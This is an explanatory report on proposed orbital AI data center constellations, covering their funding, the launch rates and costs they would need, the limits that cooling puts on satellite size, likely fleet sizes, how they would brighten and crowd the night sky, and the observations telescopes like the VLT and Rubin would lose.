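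Companies can file plans for satellites before finishing the design. Cowboy Space gave few details about its satellites when it filed in May, and it will need to modify its license before starting service, according to ISS Tracker's *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. Four months later, SatNews published *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). The company wants dawn-dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 km for its 20,000 satellites, about as many as it would take to match the number of stars visible to the naked eye at nightfall. It plans to turn the upper stages of its own rockets into the data centers. If each stage became one satellite, the fleet would take 20,000 launches. The rocket will not fly before late 2028, the target date given in Wall's *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (2026).

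In 2020 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. By January 2026 the FCC had authorized 15,000 and put off a decision on the other 14,988, SatNews (2026) reported. According to an FCC order (2026), SpaceX has also dropped a separate constellation that would have used the V-band, a higher range of radio frequencies, and will put V-band equipment on other Starlink satellites instead. S&P Global gives the company's target for 2030 as 42,000 satellites, about four times as many as it has now.

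SpaceX went from 25 orbital flights in 2020 to 165 in 2025. It tends to miss its own targets but still build more than its competitors. Its figure of a million satellites looks more like an ambition than a forecast of demand. SpaceX, quoted in the FCC notice, describes the fleet as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its sun.

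### The money so far

Quilty Space has counted $1.11 billion of investment in 2026 so far, more than five times its total for 2025. Two startups probably account for much of the increase. Starcloud raised $170 million in March, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*, and another $250 million in August. Cowboy Space raised $275 million in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to build orbital AI data centers* (2026). The three rounds total $695 million, which is more than 60 percent of the 2026 investment if Quilty counted all three.

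This would pay for only a small fleet. Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost about $35 billion over five years, even after launch prices fall steeply. At that rate, $1.11 billion buys about 32 megawatts, or some 320 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Starcloud's 88,000 satellites would total 20 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026). At the same rate, they would cost $700 billion over five years, more than 1,600 times what the company raised in its two rounds this year. A full Starmind, at 100 kilowatts per satellite, would cost $3.5 trillion every five years.

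So far investors have paid for demonstrations, which is normal for a young industry. SpaceX can also spend its own money, which a tally of investments may not include.

### Seven hundred launches a year

Giella reports that ICEF estimates it would take at least 700 launches of Starship-sized rockets a year, or about two a day, to maintain a fleet that meets 10 percent of the AI demand projected for 2030. SpaceX is developing Starship, a very large rocket, and intends to reuse both of its stages.

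An estimate like this depends on the amount of computing, the mass of the satellites per kilowatt, and the payload of each rocket. Suppose AI data centers total 100 gigawatts in 2030, in line with forecasts that Forethought cites. If ten percent of that is in space and satellites last five years, their owners must launch 2 gigawatts' worth every year. At 150 tons per rocket, 700 launches a year lift 105,000 tons, or 52 kilograms per kilowatt.

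Other sources imply lighter satellites. Forethought describes a scenario in which 1,095 launches put up 4 gigawatts, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt. The consultancy Bain estimates that deploying a gigawatt would take roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches a year. ABI Research's *SpaceX Just Solved Starmind and the Space Industry’s Biggest Bottleneck* gives a total of 2,400 tons for 165 launches of that rocket, or about 14.5 tons per launch.

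| Basis | Mass per kilowatt | Starship launches a year to maintain 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Bain | 15 kg | 200 |
| SpaceX's three-ton satellite, if it runs 100 kW | 30 kg | 400 |
| Forethought | 41 kg | 550 |
| ICEF, on the assumptions above | 52 kg | 700 |

Bain's figure is probably too low for present hardware, since Forethought puts the mass of Starlink-type solar arrays alone at nearly 18 kilograms per kilowatt. ICEF's figure is fairly cautious. If SpaceX's satellites are as light as the company says, 400 launches a year might be enough, which is still more than one a day.

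Starship would have to fly far more often to launch ICEF's fleet. It had flown 11 times by early 2026, according to Forethought. SpaceX had caught and reused the booster but had not yet done either with the upper stage, which has to survive re-entry at more than 1,400 °C. ABI Research calculates that about 20 Starship flights a year would lift as much as Falcon 9 now lifts in a year, so ICEF's fleet would need 35 times that, or about 700 flights a year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, has approved sites for at most 145 Starship launches a year.

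The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, found that the largest rockets might have to fly many thousands of times a year to build every proposed fleet. Journal of Space Commerce's *U.S. Launch Capacity Could Fall Short as Satellite Demand Surges* gives the study's highest figure as 7,000 launches a year, compared with just over 180 from US soil in 2025. That many flights would also add to pollution in the upper atmosphere.

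### The price of reaching orbit

Launching so often makes sense only if it is cheap. Forethought's cost model compares a gigawatt of computing in orbit with a gigawatt on the ground over five years. The computers cost $25.6 billion in either case. The owner of a data center on the ground also pays for a building, cooling, staff and electricity, and spreads the construction cost over 20 years. The owner of one in orbit pays for solar panels, radiators, satellite bodies and launches, and has to replace all of it after five years.

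The launch price depends mostly on how many times SpaceX can reuse each Starship. The model puts the cost of building one at $90 million. If both stages fly ten times, each flight's share is $9 million, and operations add $5 million. With 150 tons aboard, the cost per kilogram is

($9 million + $5 million)/150,000 kg ≈ $93

Launching a kilogram today costs roughly $1,500. At that price, a three-ton satellite would cost $4.5 million to launch, well above the $2.6 million that 100 kilowatts of computers cost in the model. At $100 per kilogram, the launch would cost $300,000. If each rocket flew 25 times and operations became cheaper, the price would fall to about $51 per kilogram.

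| Where the gigawatt is | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with batteries only | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Data centers in orbit break even at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram, and at $50 they are about 18 percent cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground. Both results depend on cheaper launches and on the model's assumption that equipment in orbit becomes lighter than its equivalent on Earth, by 17 percent in the $100 case and 54 percent in the $50 case.

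Broken chips are another weak point. On the ground, a technician swaps them out. In orbit they stay broken, and the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought takes a failure rate of 9 percent a year from a large cluster run by Meta. After five years the satellites would have lost

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38 percent

of their computing, so the model adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. Nobody yet knows the true rate in orbit. If it were twice as high, the same method would erase nearly all of orbit's advantage at $100 per kilogram.

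The satellites' short life is less of a handicap than it seems because, according to Pan, owners of AI hardware on the ground replace it after only three to five years. One speaker at the S&P Global webinar found it confusing that companies would pay $1.4 million for a satellite and write it off in five years, when a $500,000 communications tower can last 30.

Forethought's launch figures are what a flight would cost SpaceX, which can charge other companies more. If data centers in orbit are only a few percent cheaper than those on the ground, they may be profitable only for SpaceX. Starcloud expects Starship to open to commercial customers in 2028 or 2029.

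### Why cooling keeps satellites small

Launches limit how much mass reaches orbit, and cooling limits how much computing a satellite of a given size can do. A flat panel that radiates from both faces gives off a power P of

P = 2εσAT⁴

where A is the panel's area, T its temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect emitter. For the white paint in Forethought's model it is 0.92. At 20 °C, or 293 kelvin, each square meter emits about 770 watts. The model subtracts 137 watts for the sunlight and heat the panel absorbs, leaving 633. A 100-kilowatt satellite would then need

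100,000/633 ≈ 158 square meters

of radiator, compared with about 110 for an ideal panel at 27 °C that absorbs no heat.

That subtraction is a little too small because it is based on the paint reflecting most of the infrared coming up from Earth. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and correcting for this raises the area to about 171 square meters. But the model has one face in full sunlight, and a satellite that kept the panel edge-on to the Sun would need only about 141 square meters.

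By Forethought's formula, the panel would have to run at about 50 °C to shed 100 kilowatts from the 100 square meters that SpaceX allows for body and radiator. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, because it has to stay well below the roughly 85 °C at which today's chips slow down. At 60 °C, the same area would shed about 115 kilowatts. So SpaceX's satellite can probably run one modern AI rack but not two, and a gigawatt would take nearly 9,000 satellites or more.

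Using larger satellites would reduce the number needed, but they are hard to cool. Pan calculates that shedding one megawatt of heat would take about 1,600 square meters of radiator, roughly the area of a hockey rink. Heat would also have to travel farther from the chips to the edges of the panels, which would need to be thicker and heavier. Elon Musk has suggested running chips 20 percent hotter in kelvin. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, this would cut the radiator area by about half, but Pan objects that it would make the chips 50 to 70 °C hotter, which today's chips could not survive.

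### Two years or two decades

Musk said early in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". In July he predicted that SpaceX would launch its first AI satellite within a year and deploy such satellites on a large scale by 2028. According to Giella, ICEF expects the technology to arrive within years, not decades. Forethought thinks orbital data centers could compete on cost in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

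The mid-2030s estimate from Karen Howard of the GAO is for orbital data centers that could replace large ones on the ground, which is a harder test than Musk's, which concerns only cost. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) notes that large orbital data centers would need bigger solar arrays than anyone had launched and assembled in space as of April. The consultancy BCG estimates that satellites could take 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, thinks orbital data centers are "highly unlikely" to be practical in the next decade or two. His company has invested heavily in data centers on the ground, as Musk's has in rockets.

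In Forethought's two scenarios, the number of satellites depends heavily on how soon SpaceX can rapidly reuse Starship. In the slow scenario, rapid reuse begins in mid-2030 and SpaceX launches 4 gigawatts of satellites in 2031, equivalent to 40,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. In the fast one, rapid reuse begins in 2027, launches exceed 10,000 a year, and as much as 100 gigawatts is in orbit by the end of 2030, which would be all of Starmind. Even the slow scenario needs more than seven times as many launches as the FAA now allows, so a realistic lower estimate should be well below 40,000 satellites.

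### From a few thousand to a million

A Starship carrying 150 tons could launch 50 of SpaceX's three-ton satellites, if they fit. If each satellite lasts five years, one launch per year can sustain 250 satellites.

| Starship launches a year, carrying only data centers | Fleet they could sustain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | All the mass Falcon 9 lifts today |
| 145 | 36,000 | The FAA's present limit |
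| 700 | 175,000 | ICEF's launch rate |
| 4,000 | 1,000,000 | Eleven launches a day |

A few thousand satellites look likely by the early 2030s if Starship enters regular service, because SpaceX could afford a fleet of that size even if the satellites lost money. Tens of thousands are plausible later in the decade, but they would require a reusable upper stage and most of the launches the FAA now permits, and SpaceX will also want Starship for its internet satellites.

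Launching more than 100,000 satellites would require a higher FAA limit, launch costs near or below $100 per kilogram, and customers for around 10 gigawatts of orbital computing. A million satellites is the least likely outcome, but it isn't impossible, since Forethought considers it credible that most new computing could go to space during the 2030s. That would cost an average of $700 billion a year, and the supply of chips might run short before the supply of rockets.

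The first uncertainty is whether SpaceX can catch Starship's upper stage and fly it again without rebuilding the heat shield. Flying each vehicle about ten times would bring the cost close to $100 per kilogram, while flying it only once would keep the cost above $200. The larger fleets would be possible if the FAA raised the limit of 145 launches. The first Starmind satellites, due in 2027, should show how much computing SpaceX gets from each ton and how quickly the chips fail.

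After that, the number of Starship launches will be the best guide to how many satellites are likely. If Starship is flying 100 times a year in 2030, it can keep at most 25,000 of these satellites in orbit, even if it carries nothing else.

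## What people would see in the night sky

On 3 August 2026, the astronomers Aaron Boley, Samantha Lawler and Hanno Rein posted *Rings in the Sky*, a study of how three proposed satellite fleets would look from the ground. They took each company's satellite numbers at face value and calculated how many sunlit satellites a person would see at different latitudes, seasons and hours. In the most extreme case, with all of SpaceX's satellites in orbit and none darkened, there could be about 100 visible satellites for every visible star.

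### The fleets in the study

| Fleet | Satellites modeled | Altitude | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | 598,720 | 565–1,002 km | Two crossed dawn-dusk rings |
| SpaceX (Starmind), continued | 599,400 | 550–978 km | Shell tilted 26 to 32 degrees to the equator |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km | Two crossed dawn-dusk rings |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km | One ring, slightly off dawn-dusk |

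The two SpaceX rows add up to almost 1.2 million because the study fills every slot in the company's May letter. Spreading SpaceX's cap of a million evenly over those slots would lower the SpaceX counts given below by about a sixth.

The team simulated two versions of each fleet. In the tight version, every orbital plane keeps to the same time of day. In the relaxed version, the planes vary by up to 10 degrees either way.

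Boley's team assumed that every satellite has an area of 800 square meters, SpaceX's figure, and reflects 20 percent of the light falling on it. The area may be too small. In September, SpaceX told the FCC it might use 1,500 square meters, while Starcloud gave 1,320 and Cowboy Space 3,870. At the same reflectivity, Cowboy Space's satellites would look 1.7 magnitudes brighter than the study assumes.

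To get from size to brightness, *Rings in the Sky* treats each satellite as a matte sphere with magnitude

V = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2A/3π²)((π − φ) cos φ + sin φ)] + 5 log₁₀ d + 0.15X

where −26.77 is the Sun's magnitude, A the satellite's area times its reflectivity (160 square meters), φ the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, d the distance in meters, and X the amount of air the light passes through, equal to 1 overhead. For a satellite overhead at 1,000 km at sunset, φ is a right angle and the square bracket comes to 10.8, so

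V = −26.77 − 2.58 + 30 + 0.15 ≈ 0.8

Only about 15 stars in the whole sky are brighter than that.

Real satellites are mostly flat panels. A panel facing the Sun has its unlit back toward people on the night side of a dawn-dusk band, so modeling these satellites as spheres could overstate their brightness. The team used spheres because that model had matched the average brightness of Starlink satellites in 2020 and 2021, and because companies keep changing their designs. They also say their range of magnitudes roughly agrees with *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, which models the panels, body and radiator separately.

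The brightness ranges in the Rubin simulations and Boley's model overlap, but the typical values are far apart. In the Rubin simulations, magnitudes cluster around 6, with glints from the panels reaching 2 to 4. In Boley's model, 60 percent of the SpaceX satellites visible on a winter evening are brighter than magnitude 3. Three magnitudes is a factor of 16 in brightness, and the Rubin satellites are typically fainter even though the Rubin team assumed a solar array of roughly twice the area. The satellite counts in Boley's study are therefore more reliable than the brightnesses.

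### Where and when the view changes most

At low and middle latitudes, the rings are highest around 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. solar time, and they move quickly across the sky over the next two hours. In summer, this happens mostly in daylight. In midwinter at latitude 30°, the Sun is more than 11 degrees below the horizon at 6 p.m., and the sky is fully dark by 7 p.m.

The study counts satellites at that latitude on a winter evening, at 6 p.m. for SpaceX and Blue Origin and 7 p.m. for Cowboy Space. These are its figures for the tight version:

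| | Brighter than magnitude 0 | Brighter than 3 | Brighter than 5 | Brighter than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind | 5,100 | 66,000 | 98,000 | 110,000 |
| Project Sunrise | 280 | 4,400 | 7,100 | 7,700 |
| Stampede | 320 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| Stars | 1 at most | 56 | 500 | 1,700 |

The star counts allow for the air dimming stars near the horizon, so the last count is lower than the roughly 2,500 that a simple count gives.

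In winter near latitude 50°, parts of the rings would be visible as soon as the sky got dark. Beyond 60°, parts of them would be visible throughout the long winter night. Inside the Arctic and Antarctic Circles, parts of the rings would always be above the horizon, and they would appear to change in thickness and brightness as Earth turned.

SpaceX's tilted shell, by contrast, would mainly affect the tropics and middle latitudes. At latitude 50° it would rise only about 10 degrees above the horizon. Nearer the equator, it could cover large parts of the sky during twilight and some of the night. Boley and colleagues compare the combined shell and rings to a pair of overalls rotating across the sky.

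In an earlier simulation, described in The Narwhal, the same three astronomers predicted tens of thousands of visible satellites at midnight on the summer solstice at latitude 50°. They based this on SpaceX's January application, which included orbits up to 2,000 km. But in the August study, which uses the lower orbits from May, the rings are mainly a winter sight at that latitude.

### The ring and the X

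Lawler had already described the rings to Pultarova (2026) in July, in *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky*. The article names the same three fleets and credits its image of the simulated sky to Boley, Lawler and Rein, so the ring and the X come from the same study. Lawler says the ring would cross the sky twice a day, between about 6 and 8 p.m. and again before dawn. Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham describes the satellites as "really close together, going in the same direction".

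Pultarova attributes the X to an additional orbital inclination in Blue Origin's plan. In the study, the X comes from two sets of orbits with nearly the same inclination, all leaning several degrees past the poles. Satellites in one set cross the equator northward at dawn, and those in the other do so at dusk, so the two rings lean in opposite directions. The rings cross each other above the equator, where a person would see an X rise before dawn and another appear after sunset. At an altitude of 1,000 km, the rings would be about 19 degrees apart near the poles, and Lawler says people farther north would see two separate bands. SpaceX's dawn-dusk satellites would also form an X.

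How distinct the ring looks depends on how strictly the companies control their satellites' orbits. Scattering the orbital planes by 10 degrees turns sharp arcs into a broad spread of lights that covers much of the sky, but it hardly changes the number of visible satellites. SpaceX's count at magnitude 5 falls only from 98,000 to 93,000.

Pultarova's article also describes the ring as brighter than the full Moon, but that includes 50,000 mirrors that another company, Reflect Orbital, wants to launch to light up places on the ground at night. The SpaceX satellites in the table would together be very roughly a fifth as bright as the full Moon, even without any darkening.

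### How darkening changes the count

The ratio of 100 satellites to 1 star is a round figure. By the study's numbers, there would be almost 200 SpaceX satellites per visible star under a moderately light-polluted sky, where people can see to about magnitude 5. Under a darker sky, where people can see to magnitude 6, there would be 65, because many more stars become visible but few additional satellites do.

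These ratios all assume that SpaceX does nothing to make its satellites fainter than matte spheres. If it dimmed every satellite by three magnitudes, for example, only those counted as brighter than magnitude 3 would still be visible at a limit of magnitude 6.

| Reduction in brightness | Starmind satellites per visible star | Project Sunrise | Stampede |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
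| 2 magnitudes (6 times fainter) | 50 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 magnitudes (16 times fainter) | 39 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 magnitudes (250 times fainter) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dimming SpaceX's satellites moderately would help little, because most of them start out far brighter than the faintest objects the eye can see. Making them 16 times fainter would still leave 39 visible satellites for every visible star. But if SpaceX met its goal of keeping them all fainter than magnitude 7, almost nobody would see any of them without binoculars.

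Other astronomers' estimates for a million satellites are lower than Boley's figure of around 100,000, which is for a particularly bad hour and season. The Royal Astronomical Society's *SpaceX and Reflect Orbital plans would 'permanently scar' night sky* refers to thousands visible to the naked eye, still many more than the visible stars. In *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, John Barentine says the number could be tens of thousands at any moment.

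Shane Ross, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, turned the study's results into animations, which appear in Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever*. One shows 500,000 undarkened SpaceX satellites forming bright rings in the sky, as seen from Blacksburg, Virginia, 80 minutes after sunset. Ross also made a version based on the measured brightness of Starlink satellites, which SpaceX has already darkened. In that version, the satellites appear as scattered points of light, barely visible in the evening sky.

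Scientific American presents this second version as a best case. A recent Starlink satellite has about 105 square meters of solar panels. An 800-square-meter satellite would have to reflect a much smaller share of its sunlight toward the ground to look as faint at the same distance.

### How many satellites would match the stars

According to The Narwhal, people can see slightly fewer than 4,500 stars in an unpolluted sky. That takes excellent eyesight and a limit close to magnitude 7. In the study, 8,000 of Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites are above the horizon and brighter than magnitude 7 on a winter evening, or 15.5 percent. The number of satellites needed to match the stars is therefore

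4,500/0.155 ≈ 29,000

For SpaceX's arrangement, the visible fraction is about 9 percent, and matching the stars would take around 49,000 satellites. Fewer would be enough where people see fewer stars:

| Faintest star visible | Stars in view | Satellites needed, Blue Origin's arrangement | Satellites needed, SpaceX's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 3 | 56 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Magnitude 5 | 500 | 3,600 | 6,100 |
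| Magnitude 6 | 1,700 | 11,000 | 19,000 |
| Close to magnitude 7 | 4,500 | 29,000 | 49,000 |

Tens of thousands of satellites are enough to outnumber the stars, even at a very dark site, if the companies don't darken them. The number needed doesn't depend much on Boley's brightness model. If every satellite were three magnitudes fainter, the number for SpaceX would rise only from 49,000 to about 63,000. The time of night matters more, because at most latitudes the rings are in view only during the first and last hours of darkness.

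Where light pollution is worse, it takes fewer satellites to outnumber the visible stars. A fleet of a few thousand, which looks likely by the early 2030s, could produce as many visible satellites as stars over a moderately light-polluted town. A fleet of fewer than a thousand could match the number of stars brighter than magnitude 3, which make up most of the familiar constellations. The ICEF roadmap's warning that satellites could become the most visible points of light could therefore come true with a much smaller fleet than any company has proposed.

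Smaller, fainter satellites would change these numbers greatly. A few years ago, Lawler, Boley and Rein predicted that with 65,000 satellites from Starlink and three other internet constellations, one in 15 points of light in the sky would be a satellite. At a site with 4,500 visible stars, that means about 320 visible satellites, or 0.5 percent of the 65,000. At that rate, it would take roughly 900,000 satellites for as many to be visible as stars. Most data center satellites would be larger, and those in dawn-dusk orbits would cluster above places where night is falling.

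### Stars lost in a brighter sky

Headlines about the end of stargazing tend to merge two effects. Stars are harder to pick out when satellites outnumber them, even if every star can still be seen. A brighter sky makes stars disappear from view, starting with the faintest, as city lights do.

The second effect requires far more light. A full Moon makes a naturally dark sky more than 20 times brighter. If an undarkened Starmind gave a fifth of the Moon's light, and the air scattered it in the same way, the sky would become roughly five times as bright as normal. The faintest stars the eye could see would then be about one magnitude brighter. Moving that limit from magnitude 6 to magnitude 5 reduces the number of visible stars from 1,700 to 500, so most would disappear while the rings were high, leaving only the brighter ones.

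The same calculation for Project Sunrise gives a sky only about a quarter brighter than normal, which few people would notice. So a fleet of tens of thousands of satellites could produce more moving lights than stars without hiding many stars. The evidence supports both effects only for a fleet approaching a million satellites that have not been darkened.

The Rubin simulations give a larger increase for such a fleet, more than tenfold near twilight on a moonless night. But they spread the satellites' combined light over the sky, while a person would see most of it as separate points. Only the light scattered by the air would make the stars between those points harder to see. If that were a tenth of the total, the sky would look about twice as bright as normal. In the middle of the night, the increase drops to almost nothing.

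Darkening satellites reduces the extra glow they add to the sky more effectively than it reduces the number of visible satellites, because cutting each satellite's light by a factor of 16 cuts the glow by the same factor. Hainaut (2026) calculates in *Large or bright satellite constellations* that about 60,000 satellites no brighter than magnitude 7 would add 0.01 percent to the light of a dark sky. At that rate, a million would add about 0.2 percent.

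Lawler told Pultarova that the ring's scattered light could keep brightening the sky for up to two hours after the ring sets, as the Sun's does. That seems too long for data centers alone, because the full Moon gives more light than they would, and the sky gets dark soon after the Moon sets.

### Giant arrays

The astronomer Geoffrey Marcy considered a very different design in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*. His data center would orbit at around 500 km and generate 5 gigawatts from a solar array about 4 km on a side. At 550 km, the array would span 0.42 degrees, nearly the width of the full Moon (about half a degree), and people would see its shape without a telescope.

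The paper estimates the array's brightness by scaling up from a Starlink satellite of magnitude 6 to 7.5. The array has about 140,000 times the area, which makes it nearly 13 magnitudes brighter. That puts it between −5 and −7, brighter than Venus. Marcy expects such arrays to be visible even in daylight near sunrise and sunset, as faint shapes with bright spots where parts of the structure reflect sunlight.

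Marcy's array differs from the design SpaceX has filed. A full square 4 km on each side has 20,000 times the area of one of SpaceX's 800-square-meter satellites. The sizes that Starcloud and Cowboy Space gave the FCC in September are also thousands of times smaller than that of Marcy's array.

Twenty of the giant arrays could power as much computing as a million 100-kilowatt satellites. If the arrays were spread evenly along a dawn-dusk orbit, someone outside at sunset would see two or three brilliant objects instead of tens of thousands of points of light.

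The arrays would also block the stars they passed in front of. Marcy's paper gives the duration as minutes in one place and several seconds in another. A satellite at this height moves at about 7.6 km per second, so a 4 km array passing overhead would cover a star for only about half a second, and the star would appear to blink.

### Culture

The losses would be greatest for people who use particular stars and patterns. Bond University's *A new night sky* warns that light from satellites would interfere with Indigenous oral traditions, navigation, hunting and spiritual practice. Astronomy's *SpaceX’s Starlink satellites are about to ruin stargazing for everyone* gives a Dakota elder's example of Blue Woman, a spirit who in Dakota tradition lives in the Big Dipper, guides newborns into this world and greets people's spirits as they leave it.

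Six of the Big Dipper's seven stars are brighter than magnitude 2.5, so they would remain visible under any of the skies described above. The seventh, at about magnitude 3.3, would disappear only where people can't see anything fainter than magnitude 3. But on the study's winter evening, only 56 stars are brighter than magnitude 3, and SpaceX's undarkened fleet would add 66,000 lights at least that bright. Their motion would help people tell them from stars, but the outline of a constellation would still be hard to follow among them.

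Communities in the far north would find the rings hardest to avoid. *Rings in the Sky* includes a simulation of Project Sunrise as seen on the December solstice from latitude 68°, about the latitude of Inuvik in Canada's Northwest Territories. The Sun doesn't rise there that day, and some of the ring would be visible for all 24 hours. The rings could also be seen from cities, where many people already can't see most stars because of streetlights.

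Bond University's article also raises the problem of "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation accepts the sky it grew up with as normal. The companies plan to replace their satellites continuously, although each lasts only about five years and the old sky could in principle return if they stopped. After a few decades, fewer people would remember what the sky had looked like.

### Wildlife

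There is less evidence about the effects on wildlife. Scientific American reports that satellite light could disrupt animals that rely on dark skies for cues. Gaspar Bakos, an astronomer at Princeton, says light pollution is now concentrated in cities, while satellites would leave "no place to retreat from them". Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* lists disturbed wildlife among the reasons for asking the FCC to pause licensing until it has reviewed the environmental effects.

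The Royal Astronomical Society gives the most severe warning, that damage to the night sky could cause nocturnal ecosystems to collapse. Its warning covers both Reflect Orbital's mirrors and SpaceX's satellites, but the mirrors are much more likely to cause this. Each mirror would cast a beam four times as bright as the full Moon, while an undarkened Starmind satellite would give less light than the Moon.

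Moonlight already changes what many animals do at night, so even a fifth of a full Moon's light could matter to species that hunt or hide in the dark. Unlike moonlight, which comes and goes over a month, the rings would return at nearly the same times every evening and morning. A fleet of tens of thousands of satellites would add only a little light, and the more plausible risk is to animals that navigate by the stars. No one knows how they would respond to thousands of moving points of light.

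## What telescopes would lose

A satellite that crosses a telescope's view during an exposure leaves a bright trail in the image, and astronomers cannot recover whatever lay behind it. Sunlit satellites also brighten the sky, which hides faint objects even in parts of the image that no satellite crosses. Astronomers can compensate with longer exposures, but a sky 10 percent brighter needs exposures 10 percent longer, so the telescope can make fewer observations.

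Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), estimated both kinds of damage for the satellites that companies and governments now propose. ESO runs the Very Large Telescope (VLT) in Chile.

### Trails across the Very Large Telescope's images

Hainaut started with a list of 33 planned constellations totaling 1,766,623 satellites, a million of them SpaceX's data centers. Hainaut said in Laser Focus World's *How many satellites and mirrors lighting up the night sky* that some of the companies will go bankrupt but others will appear, so about 1.7 million is a good estimate for roughly ten years from now. That estimate seems too high, since sustaining SpaceX's share alone would take about 4,000 Starship launches a year.

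In the main simulation, each SpaceX satellite has magnitude 7 at a distance of 550 km, which is close to the company's own target. At other distances its magnitude is

V = 7 + 5 log₁₀(d/550)

where d is the distance in kilometers. This ignores the angle at which sunlight strikes the satellite, but for Starlink it matches observed brightness to within about one magnitude. Hainaut thinks magnitude 7 may be optimistic for satellites with such large panels and radiators, and also tried magnitudes 6 and 5.

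The number of trails in an image comes from a formula that Bassa, Hainaut and Galadí-Enríquez (2021), in *Analytical simulations of the effect of satellite constellations*, derived and checked against simulations:

N = ρ(A + Lωt)

Here ρ is the number of sunlit satellites per square degree of sky, A is the area of the image, L is its width, ω is the speed at which satellites cross the sky, and t is the exposure time. The first term is the number of satellites already in view when the shutter opens, and the second is the number that enter before it closes.

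Hainaut applied this to FORS2, a VLT camera that photographs a patch of sky 6 arcminutes wide, a fifth of the full Moon's width, in exposures totaling 300 seconds. About 1 hour 40 minutes after sunset, there would be 0.58 sunlit satellites per square degree overhead. The patch is so small that it would almost never contain a satellite when the exposure starts, but an average of 4.3 would cross it during the exposure. For an image taken 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side, the average would be 11.5.

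Each trail spoils a strip about 5 arcseconds wide, or 1.4 percent of an image 360 arcseconds wide, so 4.3 trails spoil 6 percent of the image and 11.5 spoil 16 percent. The worst loss is 28 percent, from about 20 trails, when the telescope points to where the satellites bunch together at the northern or southern limits of their orbits. The VLT's site loses about 10 percent of its observations to bad weather and less than 3 percent to equipment failures.

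The overhead figure may be too low. Satellites at 700 to 1,000 km cross the sky overhead at 0.4 to 0.6 degrees per second, and at those speeds the formula gives 7 to 11 trails. One of Hainaut's own sky maps shows more than eight.

The losses peak when the Sun is about 36 degrees below the horizon, roughly 2 hours 40 minutes after sunset at the equinoxes. They stay above about 1 percent until the Sun is 60 degrees below the horizon. At the VLT, the Sun is lower than that for four hours on a winter night, two hours in spring and autumn, and never in summer.

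These hours are less certain than the overall size of the losses, because Hainaut spread the Sun-synchronous half of the fleet evenly around the planet instead of along the line between day and night. The real fleet would probably do more damage just after nightfall and less later in the night.

### The Rubin Observatory's wider view

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory's camera photographs a circle 3.5 degrees across, seven times the width of the full Moon. In Hainaut's simulation, 12 to 31 satellites cross each 15-second exposure, but narrow trails spoil only a small part of such a large image.

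Brighter satellites do much more harm. A trail bright enough to saturate the camera also disturbs its tightly packed electronics, adding ghost trails elsewhere in the image. These ghost trails start to appear at roughly magnitude 7 for a satellite 550 km away.

| Fleet | Magnitude at 550 km | VLT image area lost | Rubin image area lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 internet satellites | 7 | 0.1–0.6% | not given |
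| 1,000,000 data centers | 7 | 6–16% | 1–3% |
| 1,000,000 data centers | 6 | not given | 39–162% |
| 1,000,000 data centers | 5 | not given | over 1,000% |

In each range, the first figure is for an image taken overhead and the second is for one taken 30 degrees above the horizon toward the Sun. A loss above 100 percent means satellites spoil the average pixel more than once.

In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses for brighter satellites. They simulated the effect of 998,240 data centers on a year of Rubin's planned observations. On average, about 20 percent of exposures contained a sunlit satellite, though the share rose above 80 percent at some times of year. Over the whole year, 82 percent of exposures lost no pixels.

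The damage depends heavily on the hour:

- Within about two hours of sunset or sunrise, when Rubin takes a quarter of its images, the typical image has around 100 trails. The average loss is 7 percent of pixels, and the worst image loses 96 percent.
- Later in the night, the sunlit satellites become fewer and fainter, and in the deepest part of the night most are dark.

Evenings are worse than mornings, and the southern winter is the worst season.

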